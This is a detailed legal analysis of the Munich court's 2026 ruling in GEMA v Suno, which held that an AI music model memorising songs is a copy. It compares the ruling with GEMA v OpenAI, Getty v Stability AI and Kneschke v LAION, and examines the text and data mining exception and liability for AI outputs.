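The argument that a model holds "only a raised probability" of producing a song is weaker than it sounds, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a melody has 50 decisive notes, and musical convention alone is enough to predict each one correctly two times in three. A system that had never processed the song would then produce the whole melody about once in 640 million attempts. A model that succeeds once in 340 attempts still looks unreliable, but its success rate is almost two million times higher. Unless the prompt supplies the notes,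 the information needed to produce them must be in the model's parameters.

The argument has some force for songs that a model is very unlikely to generate. Softmax, the formula that turns a model's scores into probabilities, never gives a probability of exactly zero, so in principle a model of this kind has some tiny chance of generating any song. Nobody would say that it therefore contains every song ever written, so the law needs a threshold.

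### The taste of cheese

Suno's legal expert tried to find the missing requirement in CJEU case law, starting with *Levola Hengelo*, a 2018 judgment about the taste of a Dutch spreadable cheese. The company Levola Hengelo claimed copyright in the taste and accused a competitor of copying it. The CJEU refused protection, holding that a work must be expressed in a form that others can identify with sufficient precision and objectivity, and that taste fails this test because it depends on the sensations and experiences of the person eating.

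Suno argued that if a work must be precisely and objectively identifiable, a copy of it must be too, and that the copy must be a complete and independent object with clear boundaries. A model's parameters have no such boundaries for any particular song.

The court replied that the CJEU requires identifiability when deciding whether something is a work, not when deciding whether someone has copied one. The CJEU applied the requirement in the same way in later cases about clothing and a folding bicycle. In *Levola Hengelo* itself, which concerned the taste of a spreadable cheese, the CJEU named music as an example of something that people can identify objectively.

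The judges were right about the cheese judgment, but their other replies are less complete. They wrote that on Suno's reading even saving a work as a JPEG would not infringe copyright. Suno could answer that a JPEG file has a beginning and an end and usually holds one picture, features Suno says a model lacks. The judges added that the fixation in the model is identifiable enough in any case, but they did not explain how anyone would identify it other than through the outputs.

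Suno also objected to that inference from outputs, citing the CJEU's 2011 *Murphy* judgment about an English pub landlady who showed Premier League football with a foreign decoder card. A satellite decoder holds only small fragments of a broadcast at any time, and the CJEU said that judges must look at the fragments that exist together at a given moment. Suno concluded that a court may not infer what a system contains from its output. The Munich court read *Murphy* as a ruling about timing, which seems correct. The fragments in a decoder also disappear as new ones arrive, whereas the parameters stay on the server.

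### What German scholars think

German legal scholars are still divided, which the judges attribute partly to different assumptions about what models contain. Artur-Axel Wandtke wrote in 2019 that a model can infringe the reproduction right. Paulina Jo Pesch and Rainer Böhme, who made the JPEG comparison, accept that a copy can exist even if only someone with full access to the parameters could perceive the work. Marcus von Welser argues that it makes no difference that the model fixes a work only as probabilities.

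Perhaps most usefully, Andreas Sesing-Wagenpfeil asks whether the model sets the path of generation firmly enough in advance that it describes the protected form of the work. This test turns Suno's point about probability into something one could measure, though it doesn't specify how firmly the path must be set.

For the opposing view, the court cited Benjamin Raue, who comments on section 16 in Dreier/Schulze, a leading commentary on the Copyright Act. Raue thinks there is no copy if perceiving the work requires special knowledge, such as full access to the parameters. Rejecting his view did not change the outcome, because Suno's users needed no such knowledge. The disagreement could decide a case about a model from which only researchers can extract training data.

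### The same court's ruling against OpenAI

The Munich court had developed its theory eight months earlier in *GEMA v OpenAI* (case 42 O 14139/24), which it decided on 11 November 2025. GEMA sued over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs by artists including Herbert Grönemeyer and Helene Fischer. ChatGPT had returned the lyrics largely word for word in response to simple prompts. The case covered GPT-4 and GPT-4o, two of the models behind ChatGPT.

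OpenAI argued, much as Suno did, that its models hold statistical knowledge rather than specific training data, and that users cause any infringement through their prompts. According to Osborne Clarke's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* (2025), a law firm's summary based on the court's press release, the judges found it sufficient that the parameters encode the texts in a way that lets simple prompts extract them, even though the encoding takes the form of probabilities. The judges ruled out coincidence, as they later did in the Suno case.

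Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, reports that the court found two separate reproductions, one in the model and one in the answer the user receives. The court also held that OpenAI had made the lyrics available to the public and was responsible because it had chosen the training data and built the model.

The court held that the text and data mining exception did not protect OpenAI, because it covers preparatory copies and not works that remain in the model. OpenAI also invoked section 57 of the Copyright Act, which allows the use of a work as an insignificant accessory to something else, such as a painting in the background of a film scene. The court held that a training dataset is not itself a work, so the lyrics could not be an accessory to it. It also found that the songwriters had not consented by putting their lyrics online, because at that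 time they did not have to expect anyone to train generative AI on them.

The court granted GEMA an injunction, ordered OpenAI to provide information about the use of the lyrics, and found that OpenAI owes damages, though the amount is still undecided. GEMA lost only its claim that ChatGPT's attribution of altered lyrics to the songwriters violated their personality rights. The judges declined to refer the case to the CJEU, and D Young & Co's *The future of AI and copyright law* takes this as a sign that they considered the EU rules clear enough. OpenAI has appealed.

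The ruling drew sharp criticism. Frosio (2025), a copyright scholar writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, argued that the court had misunderstood how machine learning works and mislabelled memorisation as reproduction. His post *Copyright in Formaldehyde*, on Wolters Kluwer's copyright blog, also criticised the judges for trusting selected screenshots and prompts that only looked simple. That is a fair criticism of the evidence, and a similar one applies to the six tracks GEMA chose for the Suno case, but it does not show that a memorised work can never be a copy.

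Another objection is that developers do not want their models to memorise anything. *Lost in (incidental) memorization* (Atilla-Aydın, 2025), a guest post first published on IPKat, says the court stretched the meaning of reproduction by applying it to incidental memorisation. It suggests treating memorisation as an unintended error that the law could excuse as incidental inclusion. But someone can make a copy without meaning to, and a German injunction does not depend on fault. The court had also held that section 57, the closest German equivalent of this excuse, did not apply.

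Andres Guadamuz, a copyright academic based in Britain, took a position in between. In TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*, he objected to the word "storage", at least in his translation of the ruling. He accepted that models memorise some training data, but pointed out that the author's exclusive right covers reproduction, not memorisation. The important point for him is that a model can reproduce a work. This may be the best way to read the Munich theory, because "storage" suggests a file somewhere in the model.

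### What the Suno ruling adds

The Suno judgment took a significant step by extending this theory from text to music. A language model that has memorised a lyric can return it word for word. According to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*, the tokens of memorised content had probabilities "often close to 100%". Nobody presented such figures for Suno's model, and its outputs differed audibly from the originals.

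The court therefore had to relax its own standard. In the OpenAI case it had said that the model took over the lyrics "completely". It kept the word in the Suno judgment but gave it a looser meaning. According to Conventus Law, a legal news site, the test is now what the model takes over, not how much. Retaining part of a song's content is enough, but learning general patterns is not.

This is a sensible adjustment, because copyright has always protected parts of works and altered versions of them. If the law required an exact match, a developer could avoid liability for a memorised song by using a coarse enough audio format. The drawback is that judges have to distinguish pattern from content for each song. This is easy for the long descending melody of "Forever Young" and harder for "Rasputin", where the court found a match mainly in the rhythm of the chorus.

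Other rightsholders have begun to apply the theory to other material. Taylor Wessing's *AI & Copyright Case Tracker* lists a suit that Penguin Random House brought in Munich in March 2026, also against OpenAI. The publisher claims that ChatGPT returns recognisable text from a children's book series about a dragon called Coconut, and draws pictures that resemble the original dragon.

### Why a London court said no

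On 4 November 2025, a week before the OpenAI ruling, the High Court in London decided *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty, a large picture library, had sued the developer of Stable Diffusion, an AI model that generates images. The model had been trained partly on Getty's photographs, but the judge, Joanna Smith, held that it was not an "infringing copy" of them.

By the time she decided, Getty had dropped its copyright claim about training because it could not show that any of the training took place in the UK. It had also dropped its claim about outputs, partly because Stability AI agreed to block certain prompts. That left secondary infringement, which covers people who deal in infringing copies that somebody else may have made. Bosher (2025), in *Two AI copyright cases, two very different outcomes*, compares it to importing counterfeit DVDs.

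The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 forbids importing an "article" that is an "infringing copy". An article made abroad can qualify if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty argued that this test covered the parameters of Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI had produced by copying Getty's photographs during training (Adde, 2026).

Smith accepted that an article can be intangible, so a downloadable model could count as one. But she held that an infringing copy has to contain a copy of the work. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), she relied on the statutory rule that copying includes electronic storage in any medium, and on *Sony v Ball*, an earlier case where a memory chip was an infringing copy only while it held the data. Engadget's *UK High Court sides with Stability AI over Getty in copyright case* quotes her as saying that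 the model "does not store or reproduce any copyright works (and has never done so)", so it could not be an infringing copy.

Smith also adopted the experts' account that Stable Diffusion learns statistical patterns and does not store its training images. The training dataset was about 220 terabytes and the parameters 3.44 gigabytes, a ratio of roughly 64,000 to one, or less than one byte of parameters for each of some five billion images. The model is therefore too small to hold all of its training data, but these figures do not rule out that it holds some of it, just as Suno's calculation about its own model could not rule out that it held six songs.

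### A difference of law or of facts?

Taylor Wessing point out in their case tracker that Getty had admitted that Stable Diffusion did not store copies of its works, so Smith never had to decide what follows if a model has memorised a particular photograph. The Freelance therefore overstated the conflict when it wrote in September 2026 that the Munich court had "directly contradicted" the Getty ruling.

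| | GEMA v OpenAI | GEMA v Suno | Getty v Stability AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Nine song lyrics | Six compositions | Photographs |
| Evidence that the model contains them | Lyrics returned largely word for word | Recognisable music in six outputs | None, and Getty conceded the point |
| Disputed act involving the model | Reproduction in the model | Storage on servers in Germany | Import into the UK |
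| Is the model a copy? | Yes | Yes | No |

Most of the difference between the Munich and Getty rulings seems to come from the facts rather than the law. If the Munich judges had received Getty's evidence, including its concession, they would have found no memorisation and hence no copy in the model. If Smith had received GEMA's evidence and accepted that the model contained part of each song, she could well have found that the model was an infringing copy under her own test. English law also treats electronic storage as copying.

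Some of the difference between the German and English rulings comes from the law, or at least from how the judges thought about the technology. Mondaq's *German and UK courts diverge on whether AI models infringe copyright* finds that the evidence "differed markedly", but adds that the two countries also have different concepts of reproduction. Bosher stresses that the English judge wanted to know how the model holds what it has learned, whereas the German judges thought the technical method irrelevant. An English court might accept that a model can generate a song and still decide that statistical relationships are not "storage". The Getty ruling partly supports that position, since the experts described what Stable Diffusion learns in much the same way as Suno describes its own system, which also uses a diffusion model.

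In December 2025 Smith gave Getty permission to appeal, because the meaning of "infringing copy" was a question of law "on which the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ", as she put it in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*. She refused Stability AI permission to appeal against a limited trade mark finding, according to IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*. Getty's case came before the Court of Appeal in November 2026, as Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports.

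Getty's appeal could help rightsholders more than the Munich rulings do. Its argument is based on how Stability AI made the model, so Getty does not need to show that the model retained any photographs. If Getty wins, a model trained abroad by copying protected works could be an infringing copy in Britain whether or not it memorised them. Even if Getty loses, a claimant with good evidence of memorisation could still try the argument that succeeded in Munich.

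### How easily must the song come out?

Lemley and Cooper offer an answer to the problem of the threshold, though they write about American law. They expect US courts to take a functional approach and to find a copy in a language model only if it is straightforward to extract the work. They consider this unsatisfying as policy but the most likely result under current law. (Lemley has represented AI companies in copyright cases, including Stability AI, and says that he was working for no clients as of July 2026.)

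Such a test might give different results for GEMA's six songs. The filed output of "Mambo No. 5" came from a series of four prompts, so that song seems easy to extract. For "Atemlos", with 176 prompts, a judge could reasonably find extraction too difficult, at least unless GEMA showed that more of the 352 tracks contained the song. The Munich court did not have to decide this, because it considered a copy to be a copy even if ordinary users cannot extract it.

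That is consistent with how the law treats other copies. Pirated CDs locked in a safe are still copies. But anyone can open the safe and count the CDs, while a developer has no complete method for listing what a model has memorised. On the court's broader reasoning, a company could infringe copyright by storing a model that contains songs it has never played to a user, possibly without the company or the songwriter knowing. Sesing-Wagenpfeil's requirement that the model sets the path firmly enough would be better than no limit, and a higher court could adopt it without changing the result for most of the six songs.

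The CJEU ultimately decides what reproduction means in EU law, and its first case on generative AI, *Like Company v Google*, is pending. The case concerns a Hungarian publisher's articles and Google's chatbot Gemini. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, delivered his Opinion on 3 November 2026. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he takes the view that training a language model involves acts of reproduction, and he discusses the trained model separately from the earlier stages. The Munich court had cited an earlier Opinion of his, on music sampling, for its definition of a copy.

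However, he advised the judges not to answer the questions about training. One reason, according to the CJEU's press release on the Opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), is that there is no evidence that Google trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the CJEU often follows such advice. If the court does so here, it can decide the case without saying whether a trained model is a copy of the works it has memorised.

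## Does the European exception for text and data mining cover the copying?

Suno, like OpenAI before it, relied on the exception for text and data mining, which the EU created in 2019 and which allows some copying without the author's consent. The Munich court rejected this defence for two reasons, either of which would have been enough. First, the exception can cover copies that a developer makes to prepare training data, but not songs that stay in the finished model. Second, Suno lacked lawful access to the recordings because it had bypassed YouTube's barrier against downloading.

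Both reasons are fairly sound. But the judgment also contains a much broader statement that would mean the exception rarely applies to generative AI, and this is hard to defend.

The exception mattered only for the copies in Germany. The court judged the copying in the United States under US fair use law.

### What the exception permits

Germany implements the exception, Article 4 of the 2019 directive, in section 44b of its Copyright Act. Section 44b defines text and data mining as the automated analysis of one or more digital works to obtain information, especially about patterns, trends and correlations. An example would be counting how many hit songs of the 1980s are in a minor key.

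Copyright does not protect such information, so the analysis needs no permission. But a computer cannot analyse a song without copying it, at least into its working memory and often into another format. The exception allows these copies. They serve only the analysis and do not compete with the song, so the law does not entitle the author to payment for them.

Companies can use the exception too, if they meet its conditions. The copy must serve text and data mining and be necessary for it. The person making the copy must have lawful access to the work, for example because it is freely accessible online or she has a licence. The rightholder must also not have opted out. For works on the internet, an opt-out counts only if it is machine-readable, so that the software collecting the data can recognise it. Rightholders cannot opt out of the separate exception for scientific research, in section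 60d of the German act and Article 3 of the directive.

Legal scholars disagree about whether the general exception applies to AI training, but the Munich judges held that it does. The European Commission had already discussed using data to train models in a 2018 paper on AI, and the German explanatory memorandum to section 44b expressly mentions machine learning. The directive's recitals also call for rules that do not hold back new technology.

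### Copies for the analysis and copies in the model

The Munich Regional Court I's *Final Judgment of 31 July 2026* (2026) divides the life of a model into phases, as the court had done in the OpenAI case. Förster (2026), a German law professor, describes three phases in slides on the earlier ruling. The developer first builds a dataset, which includes converting the works into tokens, then trains the model, and finally people use it.

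The exception covers the copies needed to build the dataset. During training, the developer may extract as much information as it likes. But if training also leaves the song itself in the parameters, that copy falls outside the exception, because Article 4 permits only copies "for the purposes of text and data mining" and a song in a finished model serves no further analysis.

As a rough comparison, a musicologist may copy a thousand hit songs onto her computer to count the chord changes, and she may publish her counts. But if her notes also contain the whole melody of "Forever Young", and she charges people to use them, the exception for her working copies does not cover that melody.

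Suno cited the explanatory memorandum to a 2017 reform to argue that German legislators had meant to permit every copy made in connection with mining. The judges replied that this reform dealt only with scientific research, and that Suno had not explained why the history of a German statute should matter for an EU directive. That reply is slightly awkward, because the judges cited the same page of the memorandum for their view that the analysis itself needs no permission.

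The requirement that a copy be necessary for the analysis gives the court a better argument. A model can learn what Schlager choruses have in common without retaining "Atemlos". The critics' point that developers do not want their models to memorise anything supports this argument, because an unwanted by-product of the analysis can hardly be necessary for it.

The Suno judgment is also clearer than the earlier OpenAI judgment, LG München I (2025), about what the exception covers. According to an editor's headnote to the OpenAI judgment, the exception covers copying to create training data but not copying during training, which could suggest that training itself is outside the exception. The Suno judges wrote that the exception generally applies to training models, and they excluded only the works that remain in the models.

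### Why the court refused an analogy

Courts sometimes apply a rule by analogy to a situation it doesn't cover, but only if the gap in the law is unintended and the balance of interests is similar. The judges were willing to assume that there was such a gap, since EU legislators may not have known that models can memorise works.

The judges found the interests too different, however, to extend the exception by analogy. A preparatory copy does the author no real harm, and the directive's recitals describe the harm from mining as minimal. But a copy in the model permanently impairs the author's ability to exploit the work, and the exception would give her no payment in return. The judges added that the risk of memorisation comes entirely from the developer's side, yet the songwriter alone would bear it if the exception applied by analogy.

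This reasoning fits songs that users can obtain, such as "Mambo No. 5". It is less convincing for a song that only an engineer with full access to the parameters could extract. The court considers that a copy too, but it is hard to see how it would permanently harm the songwriter's income.

### If developers cannot prevent memorisation

The judges wrote that if developers cannot prevent memorisation at the present state of the art, the exception does not cover training on copyrighted works. They gave this point a single sentence and took it from a commentary on section 44b by Katharina Kaesling and Paulina Jo Pesch. A developer could argue the opposite, that some memorisation is necessary because it is an unavoidable side effect of training.

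Suppose a developer trains a model on 2 million songs and the model memorises 200 of them. Under the court's main reasoning, the developer infringes copyright in those 200 songs, but under the broader statement it needed licences for all 2 million, because it could not rule out that the model would memorise some of them. Even the copies in the dataset would presumably become unlawful, although the judges had just said that the exception covers such copies.

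In practice, the difference is somewhat smaller than 200 songs against 2 million, because the developer does not know in advance which 200 songs its model will memorise, and a cautious one would want licences for many more. But under the broader statement, rightholders in the other 1,999,800 songs could also sue, even though the model retains nothing of those songs.

Probably no developer of a large generative model can guarantee that the model has memorised none of its training data. The statement could therefore make the exception useless for generative AI and leave it mainly for other kinds of analysis, such as sorting songs by genre.

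Suno objected that this would unconstitutionally restrict a business model that EU and German law had approved. The judges answered that neither EU nor German law recognises a business model in which a company exploits other people's property free of charge for its own profit. Their answer is too sweeping, since section 44b lets companies copy protected works for commercial analysis without paying anyone. The judges would say that copying for analysis does not exploit the works, but the parties disagreed about whether training does.

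The judges also said, more practically, that Suno could take a licence. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to conduct a business, but it also protects intellectual property. Suno had also invoked its users' freedom of information and artistic expression. The judges replied that Suno is not the only provider and that the injunction still allows generators that are licensed or do not infringe copyright.

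Licensing is realistic for well-known music, because GEMA can license a huge repertoire in one contract. It is much less realistic for a language model trained on billions of web pages, because nobody could list all their authors. The judges did not discuss this difference, although their statement covers all kinds of copyrighted training data.

The court did not need the statement to decide the case, because the memorised songs were outside the exception anyway. A higher court could reject it and still rule for GEMA. Before the Suno judgment, the legal newsletter of the German research network DFN (2026) found that recent rulings left it unclear whether companies may train AI on protected works. Advocate General Szpunar has since taken a more generous view in *Like Company v Google*. Cornelißen reports that he thinks the exception generally covers training.

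### The AI Act as a defence

Suno also relied on Article 53 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting opt-outs from text and data mining, and to publish a summary of the content they used for training. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, about six months after GEMA sued.

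Suno argued that such rules make sense only if providers can offer a model in the EU without licensing all the works used to train it. In its view, a provider that publishes the summary has done everything copyright requires.

The judges disagreed. The AI Act refers to the copyright directive but does not change the scope of its exceptions, and under recital 108 it does not affect the enforcement of copyright. The summary is supposed to help rightholders find out what a developer used, so it would be strange if publishing it defeated their claims. The Commission's template has providers list data they collected from websites, but listing a website does not give anyone permission to copy from it.

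Suno also cited the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show how they meet their duties under the Act. But according to the code's copyright chapter, "adherence to the Code does not constitute compliance with Union law on copyright".

The AI Act therefore gives Suno no defence for the memorised songs, but it supports a good argument against the court's statement about the state of the art. The Act's duty to respect opt-outs matters only where the exception would otherwise permit the copying. If developers of generative models always needed a licence for protected works, they would need permission whether or not the author had opted out, and the duty would be almost pointless for the models it covers.

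### Free to hear, but not to download

Suno's other difficulty was how it had obtained the songs. YouTube lets people stream music but tries to stop them from saving the files. Its rolling cipher hides the address of each media file and keeps changing it. YouTube's player works out the address in the background, so ordinary listeners don't notice the cipher, but Suno had to circumvent it to download the recordings.

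Suno answered that the songs were free to hear on YouTube. The judges accepted this but distinguished listening from downloading. The cipher exists to prevent downloads, and a company that unlawfully circumvents such a barrier does not have lawful access under section 44b.

Section 95a of the Copyright Act prohibits circumventing "effective" technical measures. Suno argued that the rolling cipher could not be effective, because Suno had got past it. The judges pointed out that if "effective" meant impossible to circumvent, the law would have no reason to prohibit circumvention. They also cited a November 2024 ruling by the Hamburg Higher Regional Court.

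Suno's argument about free listening is stronger than its argument about effectiveness. The directive requires lawful access to the work, which anyone who opens a YouTube video has in the ordinary sense. It does not expressly require a right to save the file. On most websites the distinction between viewing and saving does not arise, because a browser that can display a text can also save it. If every small obstacle to saving a file removed lawful access, website operators could switch off the exception without using the opt-out the law provides.

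But if permission to listen were enough, anyone with a streaming subscription could strip the protection from an entire catalogue and use it as training data. The court's view is probably right when a barrier is meant to prevent downloads and a company has to deliberately bypass it.

The finding on access also makes the result more secure. If a higher court decided that the exception can cover songs in a model, Suno would still fail this condition. The finding is less useful against developers who bought their recordings or took them from sites without such a barrier. (Circumvention also plays a part in the claim under US law, which has rules of its own.)

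### What the court left open about opt-outs

According to LG München I's *Endurteil v. 31.07.2026* (2026), the official German text of the judgment, GEMA had tried to opt out of text and data mining by declaring a reservation in its website's imprint, the page where German companies publish their legal details. The court did not decide whether the reservation was valid, because it had already rejected the exception on other grounds.

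This leaves open at least two questions that matter to songwriters: whether a sentence in an imprint is machine-readable, and whether a collecting society can opt out on its own website for recordings all over the internet. Suno collected the six songs from YouTube, and software that does this has no obvious reason to visit GEMA's imprint.

A central opt-out would be convenient for authors, who often do not control the sites where their songs appear. Developers could find it difficult to apply, because they would have to match each recording to its composition and then to the organisation that represents the songwriters.

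### Kneschke v LAION

The leading German case on opt-outs is about one photograph. LAION, a non-profit association in Hamburg, publishes free datasets for AI training. Its LAION-5B dataset has 5.85 billion entries, each containing a link to an image (not the image itself), a description and other details. To build it, LAION had to download each image and check whether it matched its description.

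One of the images was by Robert Kneschke, a stock photographer from Berlin. LAION downloaded it in 2021 from a picture agency's website, whose terms prohibited the use of automated programs. Kneschke sued over the download.

The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed his claim on 27 September 2024 (case 310 O 227/23). It rejected the exception for temporary copies, because LAION's copy was neither transient nor incidental, but it applied the exception for scientific research. Bird & Bird's *Long-awaited German judgment by the District Court of Hamburg* explains that the court therefore did not have to decide whether section 44b also applied. The court suggested in passing that an opt-out in plain language could be machine-readable. DLA Piper (2025) describes the decision as the first German ruling to examine the extent of the opt-out in the context of AI.

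On 10 December 2025 the Hamburg Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal (case 5 U 104/24). It found that LAION qualified for the research exception as a non-commercial association set up for AI research, according to the case summary *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)*. It also held that the general exception applied and that the agency's opt-out was not machine-readable, as Freshfields' *AI training copyright part 2 text and data mining under court scrutiny* reports.

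LAION could have relied on the research exception alone, which rightholders cannot opt out of. The finding on machine-readability matters more to commercial developers, which can use only the general exception. But LAION downloaded the photograph in 2021, when software was much worse at understanding ordinary language, so the same wording might count as machine-readable for a download today.

The title of Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)* overstates the appeal ruling, because the case was about building a dataset. Pesch (2025), in *The case of LAION*, had already pointed out this limit in the first-instance decision. The Hamburg and Munich rulings are therefore compatible:

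| Condition | LAION's download of the photograph | The songs in Suno's model |
|---|---|---|
| Does the copy serve text and data mining? | Yes, LAION used it to compare the image with its description | No, the songs remain in the model after the analysis |
| Was there lawful access? | Yes | No, Suno circumvented the rolling cipher |
| Was there a valid opt-out? | No, it was not machine-readable | Not decided |

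Kneschke appealed again, and the Federal Court of Justice heard the case on 3 September 2026 (case I ZR 281/25). According to *Datensatz für KI-Training*, an AFP report in Unternehmen-Heute, the presiding judge, Thomas Koch, stressed that only the dataset was at issue and that it did not matter whether anyone later trained AI with it. He confirmed that the download was a reproduction, so the remaining question is whether an exception justified it.

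Kneschke's lawyer argued that LAION had not mined data, because mining means evaluating large amounts of data and LAION compared one image with one text at a time. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a textbook example of data mining, because it produced the information that an image and a text match. LAION seems to have the better argument, since section 44b expressly covers the analysis of a single work and LAION repeated the comparison billions of times.

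A win for LAION would not be enough for Suno to win, because the Munich judges already accept that the exception can cover building a dataset. AI developers could be worse off if Kneschke wins. If the Federal Court of Justice finds that LAION's comparison is not text and data mining, many developers could lose the exception even for copying done before training. If it finds only that plain language is machine-readable, the opt-out in GEMA's imprint would become much stronger.

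The court did not rule at the hearing. Koch explained that it must refer open questions of EU law to the CJEU, which would mean a long wait for both sides. AFP had left open whether the court would make a referral, but six days after the hearing, *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (Preiss, 2026) reported that it was "poised" to do so. The decision is due on 17 December 2026, according to *Fotos für KI-Training* (Zeitgeistish, 2026).

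## Who is responsible for the outputs, Suno or the user?

Suno had made the training copies itself, but it argued that users were responsible for the outputs. The Munich court disagreed, holding that Suno makes the copy when its generator turns a simple prompt into a version of "Forever Young". It also held that Suno communicates the song to the public even before anyone types the prompt.

The court's finding on copying is convincing, because GEMA sued over the music and the music came from Suno's model. Its finding on communication to the public is also sound for tracks that users receive. The court gives weaker reasons for finding that merely offering the generator also infringes copyright.

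### Suno's argument

GEMA's staff and lawyers had typed in the complete lyrics of each song, with its title and a genre. Suno called these prompts complex and said that GEMA had deliberately misused a tool designed to create new music. It argued that this broke the causal link between the model and the outputs, and that merely providing software or infrastructure does not infringe copyright. Suno's terms of service also prohibit users from entering copyrighted material or generating anything that could infringe other people's rights.

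GEMA replied that Suno's users commonly entered the lyrics of famous songs. It cited forum posts and YouTube tutorials, including one called "Turn Famous Songs into Cash with Suno AI Remixes LEGALLY!".

Suno's argument is weaker than a photocopier manufacturer's would be, because GEMA's staff supplied only the words of the songs and Suno's generator supplied the music. A customer who copies a novel at a copy shop brings the whole novel, and most people would hold that customer responsible rather than the machine's manufacturer. Suno would have had a much better case if GEMA had sued over the lyrics, because the user had supplied every word.

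### Who makes the copy?

The outputs exist as copies in Germany in at least two places. Edge servers store a track while the system is generating it, and the user's device holds a copy in its working memory during playback. (Suno said that it keeps the finished tracks on servers in the United States.)

Under German law, the maker of a copy is the person who technically brings about the physical fixation of the work. The Federal Court of Justice confirmed this in *Manhattan Bridge* and added that courts should decide who is liable for a reproduction using the criminal law principles that distinguish perpetrators from accomplices.

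Munich Regional Court I looked at who controls the process that generates the outputs. Suno had selected the songs as training data, designed the models' architecture and trained them, and it was responsible for the memorisation. The user only set the process in motion by entering a prompt, and the judges held that this does not make someone the maker of the resulting copy.

They described GEMA's prompts as simple and open-ended. The prompt containing the title and full lyrics of "Forever Young" was open-ended only in that it did not specify the notes, but that is what matters in a case about music. Anyone who enters that prompt probably hopes to hear "Forever Young", but they contribute none of the melody.

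GEMA did not gain control over the music by repeating the same prompt or by picking the closest match afterwards. The system has already made both tracks when a user chooses between them.

The judges also considered whether EU law requires a different test, since Article 2 of the InfoSoc Directive fully harmonises the reproduction right. The CJEU has so far discussed who makes a copy only in cases about private copying. In *Ocilion*, a 2023 case about an online television recorder, it considered whether a company had given an indefinite number of people access to a copy for commercial purposes. The Munich judges thought Suno does this too. That may be right, but *Ocilion* was about the limits of the private copying exception, so it offers only indirect support for the Munich court's answer.

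### Radio recorders and sales platforms

Suno compared itself to services that German courts do not treat as the maker of a copy. One was the internet radio recorder, an online service that records songs from web radio for its users. The Munich judges, citing a 2024 ruling of the Federal Court of Justice, said that the user of such a recorder makes the copy and the service only provides the equipment. The same reasoning would have helped Suno, because German law allows people to make some copies for private use.

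The judges answered briefly that Suno's model is not a recording device. A recorder captures whatever a station broadcasts, and its manufacturer does not choose or supply the songs. Suno had put the songs into the training set, and its model could produce them without a broadcast.

The comparison with sales platforms fails for a similar reason. A marketplace displays offers that its sellers write and illustrate, so the court in *Manhattan Bridge* did not hold the platform responsible for their content. By contrast, nobody outside Suno had uploaded the melody of "Atemlos" for the generator to pass on.

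### Which prompts could make the user responsible?

The judges wrote that Suno might lose control of the process to a user who provokes the output. They meant someone who deliberately steers the result with several modified inputs, for example leading instructions or comments on earlier attempts. A user might tell the system that the second line should fall instead of rise, then that the chorus is still too cheerful, and continue until the track sounds like "Big in Japan".

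A user could be even more clearly responsible if she supplied the music herself. For example, she could upload a recording of "Daddy Cool" and ask for a near-identical version, which the model could produce without having memorised the song. GEMA did not do this, so the court did not have to decide such a case.

Responsibility is harder to assign when the user and the model both contribute. Suppose the model has memorised a song and the user also describes its bass line. One could remove the description from the prompt and see whether the melody still appears. If it does, the description made little difference and Suno should remain responsible. The court did not propose this test, but it would fit the judges' reasoning.

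Reed Smith (2026), a law firm's summary written on the day of the ruling, lists as a key point that "the provider of the AI system, not the user, is liable". That is accurate for the prompts in this case but too broad as a general rule. The ruling also doesn't protect users who do more than generate a song. Someone who posts a Suno version of "Rasputin" on her own website could infringe copyright, whoever made that copy.

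### How Suno communicated the songs to the public

Communication to the public requires an act of communication and a public that receives or could receive it. The judges examined these requirements first for the generator as a whole and then for the six outputs.

The CJEU interprets "act of communication" broadly. In *Pirate Bay*, its 2017 judgment on the file-sharing site, and in other cases, it held that giving people access to a work is enough, whatever the technology and even if nobody uses that access. The Munich court concluded that Suno communicated the songs as soon as it opened online access to a generator whose model contained them.

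The judges then considered whether Suno acted directly or only helped somebody else. If a company only helps, as the operator of a video platform may do, the CJEU looks at further criteria, especially whether the company plays a central role and acts deliberately. The Munich judges considered these criteria unnecessary because Suno was responsible for the content of its own model. Suno insisted that courts must always apply them, so the judges did so as a precaution and found that Suno met them. They reasoned that users could not have received these songs from the generator if Suno had not trained the model.

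A public here means an indefinite and fairly large number of potential recipients, who do not all have to listen at the same time. Anyone with an internet connection can register with Suno, and the application had over two million visitors in one month. The judges held that this was a public even if only one in four prompts, or one in 176, produced a recognisable song.

The actual audience was probably smaller than this number of visitors suggests, since most visitors never enter the lyrics of "Atemlos". If one in 10,000 of the 2.21 million visitors entered them once, that would make 221 prompts. At one match in 176 prompts, the generator would deliver about one infringing track a month. The share of visitors is hypothetical, and the true rate of matches is unknown. But EU law counts potential recipients, so a small actual audience does not by itself defeat the claim.

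GEMA's own staff and lawyers had received the six tracks in the case. Suno argued that the public had no access to them, because other users cannot hear a track unless its creator releases it, and the same prompt does not reliably produce the same track again. The judges replied that every registered user had access to the songs in the model. GEMA's prompts, like a test purchase in a shop, are reasonable evidence of what Suno offers every user, but they do not show how often it produces such tracks.

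The public must also be new, unless the company uses a different technical means from the one used before. A new public is one that the rightholder did not have in mind when authorising the earlier communication. This could have been a problem for GEMA, since all six songs were free on YouTube, and a link to a freely accessible video does not normally reach a new public. But the CJEU held in 2018, in a case about a photograph on a school's website, that copying a work onto another site does reach one. The Munich court reasoned that this applies all the more to a work that reaches people through an AI model. That seems right, because a songwriter who agrees to streaming on YouTube has not agreed to let an AI company supply new versions of the song.

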